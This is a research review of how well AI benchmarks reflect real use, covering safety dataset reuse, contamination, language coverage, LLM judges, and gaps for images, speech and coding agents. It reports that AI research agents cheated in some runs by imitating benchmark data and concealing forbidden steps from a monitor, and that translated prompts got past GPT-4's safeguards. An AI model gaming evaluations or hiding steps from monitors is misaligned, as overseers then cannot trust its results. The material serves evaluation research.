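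Xie and colleagues compared published safety scores for 24 models on SORRY-Bench and four other benchmarks, and found broadly similar trends. Claude and Llama 2 models looked safest, and Mistral models looked much less safe. But SORRY-Bench and SALAD-Bench both drew on AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and a set of prompts from a study of jailbreaks, so the results from at least these two are not independent.

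The disagreements in the same comparison are more informative. One version of GPT-3.5 complied with 10.7% of SORRY-Bench's requests and 33.0% of HarmBench's, while the smallest Llama 2 chat model complied with 13.9% and 0.8%. GPT-3.5 therefore looks slightly safer than Llama 2 on SORRY-Bench and far less safe on HarmBench. Xie and colleagues warn against direct comparison because the settings and scoring differed, and any of those differences could explain the reversal. Someone choosing between the two models would still want to know the reason before trusting either score.

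### How common reuse is

Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, in *SafetyPrompts*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, reviewed 144 open text datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of LLMs, published between June 2018 and December 2024. They sorted them by purpose:

| Purpose | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Several aspects of safety at once | 53 |
| Social bias | 33 |
| One specific aspect of safety | 25 |
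| Moral and social values | 23 |
| Other, such as training content moderation systems | 10 |

People, usually the researchers themselves, wrote about half of the datasets by hand. Another 26 came from templates, in which software fills the blanks in a sentence with different words. Language models generated 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023 entirely. Very few datasets contained natural conversations with a chatbot, and most were only in English.

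The number of new datasets that reused older ones rose from 10 of 43 in 2023 to 34 of 59 in 2024, and ten of those 34 consisted entirely of reused data. Röttger and colleagues suggest that this reflects a maturing field. That may be right, since building on good data is often sensible, but reuse also means that independent evidence grows more slowly than the number of datasets.

Developers used few of these datasets. The review examined 29 model releases, covering the top 50 entries on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in July 2024. Developers reported no safety evaluation for 13 of them. Across all 29, they reported results on just 14 of the open datasets, most often TruthfulQA (eight releases) and BBQ, a test of social bias (six). For 11 releases, developers used private safety data, which outsiders can't inspect. Nine popular benchmark collections, including RewardBench, together used 26 of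 the open datasets, but 17 of these appeared in only one collection.

These counts are more than two years old, and developers now publish much longer safety reports. But the most popular open datasets, which date from 2020 to 2022, were already old when the counts were made. In two of them, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, the model has to continue a piece of text. That format suited the models of those years but doesn't resemble how people use a chatbot.

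Bean and colleagues found similar practices across benchmarks of all kinds. About 27% combined convenience sampling (taking whatever data is easy to get) with other methods. The paper's results list another 12.3% that used only convenience sampling, which would bring the total to 39%, but its recommendations mention only the 27%. Only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing models. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (mean kappa of 0.52).

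The lack of statistics matters more when datasets are small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) argues that many safety datasets are too small to compare systems reliably, yet researchers keep using them to do so.

Bean and colleagues recommend that developers write new items where they can. They say developers who reuse old items should disclose this, report the strengths and weaknesses of the original, explain every change, and compare models' scores on the old and new versions. This comparison is the most useful step, because a change in the models' ranking shows that the modifications mattered. SORRY-Bench partly meets these recommendations by documenting its sources and comparing scores across benchmarks.

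### Contamination

Reused items have usually been public for years, so they are likely to be in the training data of new models. A model trained on these items may score well because it has memorized them. Developers can train on test questions without meaning to, because web pages, code repositories and research papers reproduce them.

Safety benchmarks can also be contaminated when they reuse data that developers train on. SALAD-Bench includes requests from Anthropic's preference data, which developers have used to train models as well as to test them. A developer who trains on this data in good faith may teach a model how to respond to some of the exact requests in the benchmark. The model would then look safer on SALAD-Bench than on new requests with the same intent.

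Ulurmak and Kurban, whose 2026 survey covers 373 studies, compare several ways to detect contamination:

- With the training data, researchers can search for the test items, and can use a language model to find reworded copies. Most developers keep that data private.
- With access to the probabilities a model assigns to words, they can use a method such as Min-K% Prob. It looks at the least expected words in a passage. If the model finds even those fairly likely, it has probably seen the passage before. Rewording the passage weakens the signal.
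- With access only to answers, they can compare a model's score with its score on a similar reference test, as ConStat does. A suspiciously large advantage on the public benchmark suggests contamination, provided that the two tests really are comparable.

GSM1K is a well-known example of comparing a benchmark with a reference test. Researchers at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. Some leading models did about equally well on both sets, while some Phi and Mistral models did noticeably worse on the new problems. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to have larger gaps between their two scores. This makes memorisation a plausible explanation, although small differences in difficulty between the sets are hard to rule out.

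None of these methods can prove that a benchmark is clean. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that "no contamination detected" applies only to one method with one kind of access, and that a clean benchmark can become contaminated the next time someone crawls the web. *FUSE* goes further and treats exposure during training as impossible to measure from within a study, so it checks only for duplicates and overlap between its own datasets.

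Keeping test tasks unpublished is more reliable. WildBench's developers arranged with the WildChat team to leave their chosen tasks out of the public release. This works only for new material, since questions that are already online, like AlpacaEval's, which date from 2023, can't be withdrawn.

### Checking a benchmark by hand

Researchers who must use old benchmarks can at least inspect them first. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in small open models. The agents tried to raise scores on public benchmarks, so any flaw in a benchmark could have led them to favor the wrong method.

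Before admitting a benchmark, the team read about 25 of its items and 25 responses from a model. They checked that the labels were right, that the responses showed the intended behaviour rather than a misunderstanding of the task, and that the test ran in about 30 minutes. Benchmarks for the same problem also had to differ from one another in subject, method of construction, scoring or form of interaction. The team counted each template as one item, however many versions it produced, which avoids the duplication found in *FUSE*.

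These checks take perhaps an afternoon and would catch many of the faults described above, but they can miss less frequent ones. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no wrong label about 28% of the time. Requiring benchmarks to differ is also weaker than requiring them to be independent, because two benchmarks with the same source could pass if they used different scoring.

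For each problem, the team hid one further benchmark from the agents to test whether the improvements carried over. For power-seeking and privacy, the hidden benchmark was a separate part of one that the agents were already optimising, so success on it is weaker evidence than success on an unrelated test. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an automated audit in which a language model invents new scenarios and converses with the model being tested. The best methods also did better than the untrained models in almost all of these audits. Since Petri's scenarios don't come from any of the benchmarks, this result is harder to explain by shared source data or memorised items.

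The hidden tests were necessary because agents sometimes cheated. The agents never saw the test items, and a monitor rejected code that used benchmark data, but the team still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. In some, the agent had built training data to imitate the benchmark, which a search for exact copies of test items would have missed. In others, it had concealed a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data.

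## Which languages and countries are missing?

Benchmarks made from chat logs and web pages cover few languages. WildBench has only English tasks because Lin and colleagues left out WildChat's non-English conversations. Fewer than 200 of MixEval's 4,000 items are in languages other than English. AlignBench, by Liu and colleagues, is entirely in Chinese.

ChatGPT's users are far more varied than the benchmarks. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active adult users on personal plans now write mainly in a language other than English. Most of the chat logs fall between the two in variety.

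| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 100% | None |
| MixEval | 95% | Under 200 items in total |
| AlignBench | None | Chinese only |
| ShareGPT | 92% | French 2% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78% | Portuguese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish lead |
| ShareChat | 62% | Japanese 18% |
| WildChat | 53% | Chinese 13%, Russian 12% |
| ChatGPT users | Under half | Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic lead |

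The rows count different things (items, turns, conversations or users), so small differences between them mean little. The English share of ShareGPT also depends on which version is measured. *WildChat* reports 92%, but *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) found that just over 70% of the conversations in another version were in English.

WildChat's English share looks about right, but its mix of other languages doesn't match ChatGPT's. Chinese and Russian make up a quarter of its turns, and Spanish less than 3%. About a quarter of its users had IP addresses in Russia or mainland China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, so a free chatbot that required no account was probably more attractive there. If Lin and colleagues had kept every language, WildBench would have gained many Chinese and Russian tasks but few Spanish ones.

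A language can be missing from a benchmark altogether, present only in translation from English, or represented by too few native items to give a stable score.

### Languages with no items

A language missing from a benchmark is a coverage gap. Suppose half of all requests are in languages other than English, and a model fails on 2% of the English ones. Its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 51%. An evaluator can narrow that range only by assuming that the model behaves similarly in other languages, which is a poor assumption for safety.

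*AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) summarises two early experiments on model safety in languages other than English. In 2023, researchers used Google Translate to put the harmful prompts in AdvBench into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The translated prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. In the second experiment, all four models tested on XSafety, a benchmark with 14 safety categories in 10 languages, gave unsafe answers more often in other languages than in English.

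Those models are obsolete, so the 79% shouldn't be applied to current ones. But *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a review from this year which found that safeguards still weaken sharply on low-resource languages and on messages that mix two languages. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) report in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* that developers have largely dealt with single-message multilingual attacks, but that attacks spread over several turns still work.

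Few safety datasets could detect such differences. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 113 of the 144 datasets Röttger and colleagues reviewed were only in English. A dataset that lists a dozen languages may also have large gaps in some of them. Onuoha and colleagues audited two groups of African languages and found no natively written items on self-harm or sexual content in either. A developer could truthfully report testing a model in those languages without having tested how it replies to someone who writes about suicide in one of them.

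### Items translated from English

Translation is the quickest way to fill these gaps. It also keeps the subject matter the same across languages, so differences in topic can't explain why a model scores differently in English and Hindi.

*HinTel-AlignBench* (Chigrupaatii, Kanishka and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test models that answer questions about images in Hindi and Telugu. "Align" refers to the matching English version of each item. The benchmark measures ordinary question answering, not alignment in either sense, but it is useful here because it contains both translated and native items.

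About 70% of its roughly 4,000 items per language come from three English datasets. Software translated these items, and a proficient speaker checked each one. The other items have Indian sources. Some are questions with diagrams from the JEE, the national engineering entrance exam, which is offered in Indian languages as well as English. GPT-4.1 wrote the rest as multiple-choice questions based on the captions in VAANI, a collection of photographs from Hindi- and Telugu-speaking regions.

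For each Indian language, the table shows how many percentage points the models' average score was above or below their score on the English versions.

| | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| **Translated from English** | | |
| Everyday photographs (VQAv2) | −12.5 | −3.5 |
| Practical and spatial questions (RealWorldQA) | −8.5 | −8.2 |
| Arithmetic with shapes (CLEVR-Math) | −15.6 | −9.1 |
| **From Indian sources** | | |
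| Engineering exam (JEE) | −2.3 | −6.3 |
| Regional photographs (VAANI) | +2.1 | −0.5 |

The paper reports gaps of 8.3 points for Hindi and 5.5 for Telugu, although the Hindi scores it lists give an average gap of about 7.3. One small model, Qwen2.5VL-7B, scored 26 points lower in Hindi than in English, and the average gap for the other eight is about 5 points. The Telugu figure comes from a different set of five models, so it doesn't show that models are better at Telugu than at Hindi. On the translated items, the three models tested in both languages averaged 61.5% in Hindi, 62.5% in Telugu and 68.6% in English.

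A model that scores well in one Indian language won't necessarily score as well in another. On RealWorldQA, GPT-4.1 scored 75% in English, 71% in Hindi and 61% in Telugu.

In Hindi, the gap was much larger on the translated items than on the native ones. The tasks differ too much to tell whether translation exaggerates models' weakness in Hindi. The Hindi exam questions were so hard that models averaged about 20% in either language. The VAANI questions were easy, and Chigrupaatii and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 wrote wrong options that were too easy to rule out.

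They also looked at VAANI questions that models got right in the Indian language but wrong in English. Some English versions had lost part of the meaning. In others, the question was about words in an Indian script in the photograph, but the answer options were in English. So the English version can be at a disadvantage when the material comes from India.

Even a perfect translation reflects the concerns of the people who wrote the original. Hardly anyone in India would ask a question about a US tax form, even if it were translated into flawless Hindi. Chigrupaatii and colleagues sorted GPT-4.1's errors on the Telugu VAANI set and found that 32% came from not knowing something about India or from misreading its cultural context. The share was the same when the questions were in English. An English test about India could therefore reveal errors that a Telugu translation of an American test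 would probably miss.

Safety benchmarks can omit whole categories of risk. *AlbanianLLMSafety* describes work on Chinese models that identified risks absent from English benchmarks, including political sensitivity and culturally specific misinformation. Places that share a language may not share these concerns. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) introduces a separate benchmark for Taiwanese Mandarin, arguing that detecting harm in Taiwan requires local knowledge.

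Translators sometimes have to preserve the original's point of view. For *PAMUK-BENCH*, Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues (2026) had 10,200 English image prompts translated into six languages. They told reviewers to put fidelity to the English above correctness in their own language, and even to reproduce intentional typing errors. The prompts came with human ratings, which would no longer apply if a translation changed what the prompt asked for. The rule is sensible for comparing models across languages, but it prevents translators from adapting a prompt to what a Romanian or Arabic speaker would have written.

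### Too few native items

Native questions avoid these problems but take longer to write and check, so benchmarks often have few of them. CVQA, a benchmark of culturally specific questions about images, has about 300 for each Indian language it covers. General multilingual benchmarks can be smaller still. Among those that Chigrupaatii and colleagues compared, AyaVisionBench has 135 Hindi items and xChatBench has 50.

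For a model that answers a share p of n independent items correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a score of 60%, this gives:

| Items in the language | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.6 points |
| 135 | ±8.3 points |
| 300 | ±5.5 points |
| 4,000 | ±1.5 points |

With 50 items, an evaluator can't tell a model that would score 60% on a larger test from one that would score 70%. Safety failures are harder to measure because they are rarer. A model that responds badly to 2% of requests has a 36% chance of a perfect score on 50 items. Pooling ten languages with 50 items each gives a reasonably precise average, but it can hide one language in which the model does very badly.

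### What people ask in four countries

Translating or expanding a benchmark doesn't settle which questions it should include. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, which shares its main title with the earlier study by Chatterji and colleagues, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The conversations date from December 2022 to February 2026. They recruited 1,252 people through Clickworker, a site for small paid online jobs, and paid them to export their full ChatGPT histories. A program on each participant's computer removed names and contact details before upload.

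This is in one respect a better record of ordinary use than WildChat, because participants used the normal ChatGPT product and wrote most of their messages before they could have heard of the study. But they were volunteers, and two-thirds were men. Many were students or gig workers, and few had salaried office jobs. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore don't treat the results as national estimates.

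More than half of the conversations in every country were personal, from 55.0% in Nigeria and 55.4% in Pakistan to 61.5% in India and 63.7% in Brazil. Work accounted for 18.5% of conversations in India, compared with the 27% that Chatterji and colleagues reported worldwide. The sample's many students probably explain part of the difference, and the labels may explain some too, because the new study counts coursework separately from work and uses a different classifier. The 18.5% is weak evidence about India as a whole, but it shows how far one group of users can differ from the global average.

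Conversation topics differed more clearly between countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used software to group similar conversations within each country, then labelled the groups. The largest group was health and wellness in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%), and translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan (7.2%). Current affairs was the second-largest group in Nigeria (7.0%). Religion stood out as a theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan. Advice on earning money online was common in India and Pakistan, though recruiting people from a site for online jobs would tend to produce that result.

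A benchmark built from one country's requests can therefore miss a common use in another. Suppose a model gets a third of Urdu–English translations wrong. These errors would add 2.4 percentage points to its overall failure rate for the Pakistani participants, but a benchmark built from the Brazilian conversations would probably miss them.

Convenience samples can't establish how much of this variation comes from differences between countries and how much from who signed up. Other data suggest that countries do differ. Ma and colleagues found that the share of work-related use in WildChat varies widely by country. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which uses production traffic, reports that requests involving images and other media make up 7.8% of messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

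The four-country data also show that an English-only filter can change the mix of conversations within one country. In India, it would keep 88.6% of conversations in which people asked ChatGPT to do a task, but only 68.7% of those in which they mainly expressed feelings or reflections. The pattern was similar in Nigeria and Pakistan.

These percentages are rough because the language detector is unreliable on Hindi and Urdu written in Latin letters, and a human reader agreed with only 35% of the classifier's "expressive" labels. Within a single subject, the language gap was usually small, so people mostly seem to switch languages when they switch subjects. A benchmark maker who kept only English would still lose more of the conversations about relationships, health worries or religion. In the expressive conversations that one researcher read in full, nearly everyone also wanted information,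 advice or help, so a model can answer them well or badly.

### Who asks and who judges

The people in a sample also determine which answers count as good. PRISM, the dataset Kawano and colleagues used to demonstrate biased sampling, shows this without the complication of translation because every participant spoke English. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Each opening message went to up to four models, and the participant rated every reply from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

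Kirk and colleagues let participants choose their own subjects, but asked them to make some conversations about their values and others about something controversial. They grouped the opening messages into 22 topics, then estimated how age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth affected the chance of raising each one. About 11% of these relationships were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. People born in the United States asked about abortion more often than people from any other region, and older participants raised elections and travel more than younger ones. A benchmark built from American conversations would therefore reflect some American controversies, even if every item were a sincere question.

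The differences shouldn't be overstated, because the team's instructions about what kind of conversation to have strongly affected the topics, and people from different backgrounds often asked nearly the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked "Does God exist?" Even when participants asked the same question, they differed in which answers they preferred.

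Model rankings also changed with the region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among people in Africa than among all participants, while Llama 2 7B ranked seven places lower among people in Asia and PaLM 2 four places lower in the United States. Some of these differences are probably noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings varied a lot between random groups of 100 people. People in different regions also asked about somewhat different things, so a model may have ranked lower in a region because of the questions asked there rather than local taste.

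Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose a model for everyone. In the US sample, a model chosen only by men tended to suit the other participants less well than one chosen by a representative group of the same size. No model suited everyone, and even the most popular one was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among the four options. A single helpfulness score averages over people who want different things, so a developer has to decide whose preferences to include as well as whose questions.

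### Judges and test items from language models

LLM judges are least reliable in languages such as Telugu and Yorùbá. They are also especially tempting to use in these languages, because human graders are harder to find than for English.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual research. In 23 of them, researchers checked the judge against people or reference answers in at least one language, but not always the one that most needed checking. One team built a judge for conversations in five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. In three other papers, researchers used judges on low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá, without any such check. None of the 33 papers covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

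A judge should give the same verdict on the same answer whichever language it is in. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this with parallel material in 25 languages. Fleiss' kappa, used here to measure how well the same judge's verdicts agreed across languages, averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training fixed the inconsistency. Some of the disagreement could come from differences between the translations, but a kappa of 0.3 is low enough to make comparisons between languages doubtful.

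The errors can also lean in one direction, whereas random errors would mostly add noise. The same review describes a study of GPT-4 as a judge in nine languages, which found that it tended to give high scores when human graders disagreed. The tendency was strongest in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. Such leniency can hide the difference between languages that an evaluator is looking for. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 4% of English requests and 6% of Bengali ones. If the judge detects 90% of the bad answers in English but only 60% in Bengali, the measured failure rate is 3.6% in both.

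Developers also use language models to write test items, which causes further problems. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in low-resource languages, translate them into English and grade all three models' translations. On average across four languages, each model ranked itself first.

The generated texts seem to be part of the reason. In Bemba, spoken in Zambia, and Aymara, spoken in the Andes, all three models used a less varied vocabulary than human authors. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated short sequences of words many times, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Such repetitive text may be easier to translate for the model that wrote it than for other models. The advantage shrank when Xu and colleagues selected each model's most varied texts and used a separate scoring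 program instead of an LLM judge.

They repeated the experiment with open-ended requests like those on Chatbot Arena. This time they measured bias as the average rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two models give it, so a negative number means the model favours itself.

| | English | Korean | Bemba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.02 | +0.07 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.22 |
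| Claude Opus 4 | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that models' bias towards themselves is close to zero in English and Korean and much stronger in low-resource languages. That fits the results for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 favoured itself by about the same amount in all three languages. The experiment has no human rankings, so a model that ranks itself highly could occasionally be right.

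Among other remedies, they recommend generating test material in languages that the models know well. A developer who wanted a Bemba benchmark would then have to translate the material from English or another major language, so the benchmark would again consist of questions that no Bemba speaker had asked.

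## Which modalities and kinds of use are missing?

MixEval, WildBench, AlignBench and Arena-Hard consist entirely of text. But people also give AI assistants photographs, speech, spreadsheets and access to their software, and some assistants remember earlier conversations. If someone photographs a pill bottle and types "is this one safe to take?", a text log contains only the question. Without the photograph, an evaluator can't tell whether the answer was right or give the same request to a new model.

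The error formula needs one more variable to describe this. Let c be the context, meaning everything the model can use besides the words of the current request: an image, a tone of voice, a file, a tool or a history with the user. The overall failure rate in real use is then

Σ p(x, c) f(x, c)

where the sum runs over every combination of request type and context. A text-only benchmark measures f only for requests without such context, however well its topics match real use. If a benchmark leaves out the 7.8% of ChatGPT messages that involve images or other media, a model that fails on 3% of the rest could have an overall failure rate anywhere from 2.8% to 10.6%.

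### Images chosen to fit a list of tasks

*AlignMMBench* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models answer Chinese-language questions about images. It has 1,054 images and 4,978 question-answer pairs, and measures alignment in the sense of helpfulness. A harmful answer scores 2 out of 10, but none of the tasks is designed to elicit one.

The team chose 13 types of task, such as counting objects, explaining memes and reading charts, and wrote search keywords for each, such as "fruit stall" and "crowds" for counting. They used web crawlers to collect more than 20,000 images matching the keywords from Chinese sites such as Baidu, then picked out a varied selection. For 11 of the 13 task types, they wrote a question for each image. ChatGLM, a Chinese language model, then reworded each question several times, and people checked that the meaning hadn't changed.

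Only the other two task types, which the team calls "dialogue context", use real user requests. The requests came from a Chinese AI assistant app aimed mainly at professionals and students. One task tests whether a model uses information from earlier in the conversation, and the other tests whether it corrects a mistake after the user points it out.

Wu and colleagues describe the benchmark as curated from "real-world scenarios and internet sources". The images were found online, but for most of the benchmark the questions and the mix of tasks reflect what researchers thought worth testing. Someone who photographs a fruit stall probably wants to know what a fruit is called or whether the price is fair, not how many melons there are. The team also removed images with unidentifiable objects or text, which makes grading easier. But people often ask about blurred photographs, and a good assistant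 should say when it can't read a label.

The rewordings vary the phrasing but add no new uses. Wu and colleagues use them to calculate an "alignment score", which is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a model's scores across different wordings of the same question. This measures consistency rather than helpfulness or safety, so a model that answers badly however the question is worded can still score well. Yi-VL averaged 4.25 out of 10 for answer quality, against GPT-4o's 6.41, yet its alignment score was slightly higher (1.20 against 1.18).

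The team also ran GPT-4o without showing it the images, and its average fell from 6.41 to 2.13. This is good evidence that most of the questions depend on the picture. The two tasks with real requests depend on it least:

| GPT-4o's score out of 10 | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Using earlier turns (real requests) | 6.41 | 5.14 |
| Correcting a mistake (real requests) | 4.43 | 3.41 |
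| Reading charts | 7.23 | 2.88 |
| Counting | 5.20 | 1.22 |

Earlier turns probably describe the image, or the user is asking mainly about the text. Either way, the most realistic part of AlignMMBench tests vision less well than the other parts do.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that the benchmark covers only Chinese and that the judge, a text-only model, can't see the images and so relies on detailed reference answers written by people. They don't list the source of the questions as a limitation, although it matters more for claims about real use.

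### Web questions and Arena conversations

*MixEval-X*, by Ni and colleagues, covers eight combinations of input and output, including questions about images, video and sound, requests to generate them, and requests to plan actions. For questions about images, video and sound, it matches web queries to existing test questions, as MixEval does.

The method compares only the text of the two questions, which is a serious weakness when most of the meaning is in the picture. If someone posts a photograph of a yellowing tomato plant and asks "what's wrong with this?", the closest match in wording could be a question about a faulty diagram. Questions about images in *MixEval-X* average only 12 tokens, so there is often little text to match.

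Ni and colleagues couldn't find suitable existing tests for generating media or planning actions, so they started from web queries. They considered these not clean or challenging enough, and had language models turn them into new tasks. In the 200 action tasks, the model has no working tools. It reads a short description of a situation, or sees an image of it, and writes a list of steps, which another model grades against a reference answer. The steps are never carried out, so the model can't make mistakes such as deleting the wrong file or misreading an error message.

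The paper reports correlations with rankings based on real users' votes only for questions about images, where they were 0.981 with one public leaderboard and 0.963 with another. Ni and colleagues had no stable leaderboard to compare with for the other seven combinations. The benchmark is at least 99% English, and no question about an image, video or sound has a follow-up.

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) mostly pairs people's own questions with their own images. It contains 230,000 conversations that about 73,000 people had with 45 models on Chatbot Arena between February and September 2024. Judging by their questions, these people probably worked mostly in science and technology. The conversations include many STEM problems, requests that involve reading text in an image, and toy problems such as jokes and riddles. Chou and colleagues warn that medical and geospatial uses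 and visual assistance are underrepresented.

The shortage of visual assistance questions could matter a great deal to blind users. *MixEval-X* draws on existing tests that include DocVQA, which has questions about documents, and VizWiz, which has questions that blind people asked about photographs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94.6 on the DocVQA items and 62.5 on the VizWiz items. The model is old, and the two sets may differ in difficulty and the quality of their answer keys. Still, a benchmark full of document questions could make a model look much better than a blind user would find it.

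VisionArena's website and privacy rules affected the data too. A "random image" button gave visitors pictures from a preset collection that included New Yorker cartoons and paintings. About 15% of the 200,000 ordinary chats use one of these pictures, and the questions about them may not reflect any need. Before release, the team also used automated tools to remove content containing human faces or other identifying details. This was right for privacy, but it excludes requests that a safety benchmark would need, such as a parent asking about a rash on a child's face or someone trying to identify a stranger from a photograph.

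Even on one website, the mix of requests depends on how people use it. Visitors who chatted with a model they had chosen asked more often about homework and diagrams, while those who compared two anonymous models asked more often for captions, humour and creative writing. Chou and colleagues suspect that the first group wanted free help with daily tasks. If so, a benchmark built from the comparisons, which are the conversations with votes, is further from everyday use than one built from the single-model chats would be.

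### Requests made aloud

A transcript leaves out how someone spoke. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) give the example of "I'm fine", which can express reassurance, irritation, sarcasm or distress depending on the voice. They tested whether voice assistants respond to such differences and found that some still relied largely on the words. A text log also can't show that a model misheard, since its reply can make sense for the words it misheard.

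Several recent datasets come close to recording real spoken requests, but each lacks something:

| | Where the words come from | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| WildSpeech-Bench | Mostly questions people typed to WildChat | Synthetic, apart from 100 scripted recordings |
| *Reject or Not?* | Speech to smart-home devices | Synthetic |
| *Mind the Gap* | Paid participants trying out assistants | Real |
| Voice Arena Goal | Callers with assigned booking tasks | Real |
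| Voice Showdown | People's own conversations | Real, but Scale has announced no release of the recordings |

In *WildSpeech-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took English queries of fewer than 50 words from WildChat. They kept those that two language models rated as reasonably common and at least 5 out of 10 for difficulty, then removed ones that people would be unlikely to say aloud. They used software to turn the remaining 1,000 into speech in voices of different ages, and added background noise. Two speakers recorded another 100 items designed to test pauses, stress, tone, stuttering and words that sound alike. The benchmark is useful for testing whether a model can cope with noise, but its topics still come from queries people typed.

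The 11,913 samples in *Reject or Not?* (2025) come from manufacturers' logs of what people said to smart-home devices, but the researchers published only transcripts and synthetic speech generated from them. This protects people's privacy, since a voice recording can identify the speaker, but it removes their accents, hesitation and tone.

People also use voice for different things than text. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking by Scale, an AI data company, based on conversations in its own chat app. The app occasionally gives a user two answers to a spoken request and asks which is better. Chitchat makes up 40% of these requests and general questions 33%, while each kind of technical task is below 3%. A speech benchmark made by reading Arena-Hard aloud would therefore consist mostly of requests that people rarely speak. Scale's figures also understate the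 share of the simplest requests, because the company leaves out greetings and anything shorter than five seconds.

Some of the failures are unlikely to appear in a text log. GPT Realtime 1.5 replied in English to about 20% of requests in other languages. One user mentioned an interview with "Quest Management" and got information about risk management. When another spoke a Nigerian language, the model treated it as incoherent speech and recommended mental health assistance.

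Transcripts may be enough for most spoken requests. In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Held and colleagues (2025) paid 484 people to try six systems that take speech and reply in text, and collected 7,500 votes. The most popular system transcribed the speech and passed the text to a small language model. About 77% of use fell into categories where people spoke mainly because it was quicker than typing. But participants compared two written replies to a single request, so the experiment couldn't test how an assistant sounds or whether it keeps up in a long conversation. The remaining requests, in which the voice itself carries information, may include some of the most serious, such as a frightened person saying "I'm fine".

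Existing speech benchmarks predicted these participants' preferences poorly. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was at most 0.33 for all 20 benchmarks. The individual figures are rough because there were only six systems to rank, but Li and colleagues found no benchmark that strongly predicted preferences.

Newer recordings don't fill the gap. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) introduced the Voice Arena Goal Dataset of 200 phone-style conversations, in which callers book or change a flight that the researchers specified. Only 160 of the calls involve AI, and the other 40 are to a human agent for comparison. There appears to be no spoken equivalent of WildChat, meaning a public collection of recordings in which people ask a voice assistant for things they actually want. This is probably the clearest gap in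 the public data.

### Files and tools

Many people now ask an assistant to work on a document or a program. The prompt may be only "fix this", with everything that matters in the file. *MiroEval*, the benchmark for research assistants, includes 30 tasks with attachments such as PDFs and spreadsheets, and most systems scored 3 to 10 points lower on these than on its text-only tasks. But the developers filtered out users' requests that included confidential documents or private financial records before adapting the rest for the benchmark, and those are some of the files people most need careful help with.

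An *agent* is a system that can act through tools, for example by editing files or running programs. Each such action is a tool call. Public logs of real agent use exist for programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The sessions come from developers who had installed software that records their work with agents such as Claude Code and publishes it alongside their code.

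The sessions show problems that would not show up in a prompt and a final answer alone. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Yet a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, so many seem to have ended well only because users kept intervening.

These developers are early adopters. The recording tool also saves sessions when they commit code, so attempts they gave up on are less likely to appear. The average success rating was 73.2, but Baumann and colleagues calculated that if abandoned sessions missing from the data made up 20% of all sessions and deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6.

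*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) did not require users to opt in, and it kept failed attempts. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, displays a shortened log whenever someone runs its cloud agent on a public project, and the researchers downloaded the full versions. They collected 635,886 sessions from 40,565 projects, including sessions that ended in errors. GitHub's own Copilot agent accounted for 98.8% of the recorded runs, so the dataset contains little evidence of how other agents behave. It also lacks private company code. Microsoft researchers studied 13.5 million coding conversations from production use, but they published only totals.

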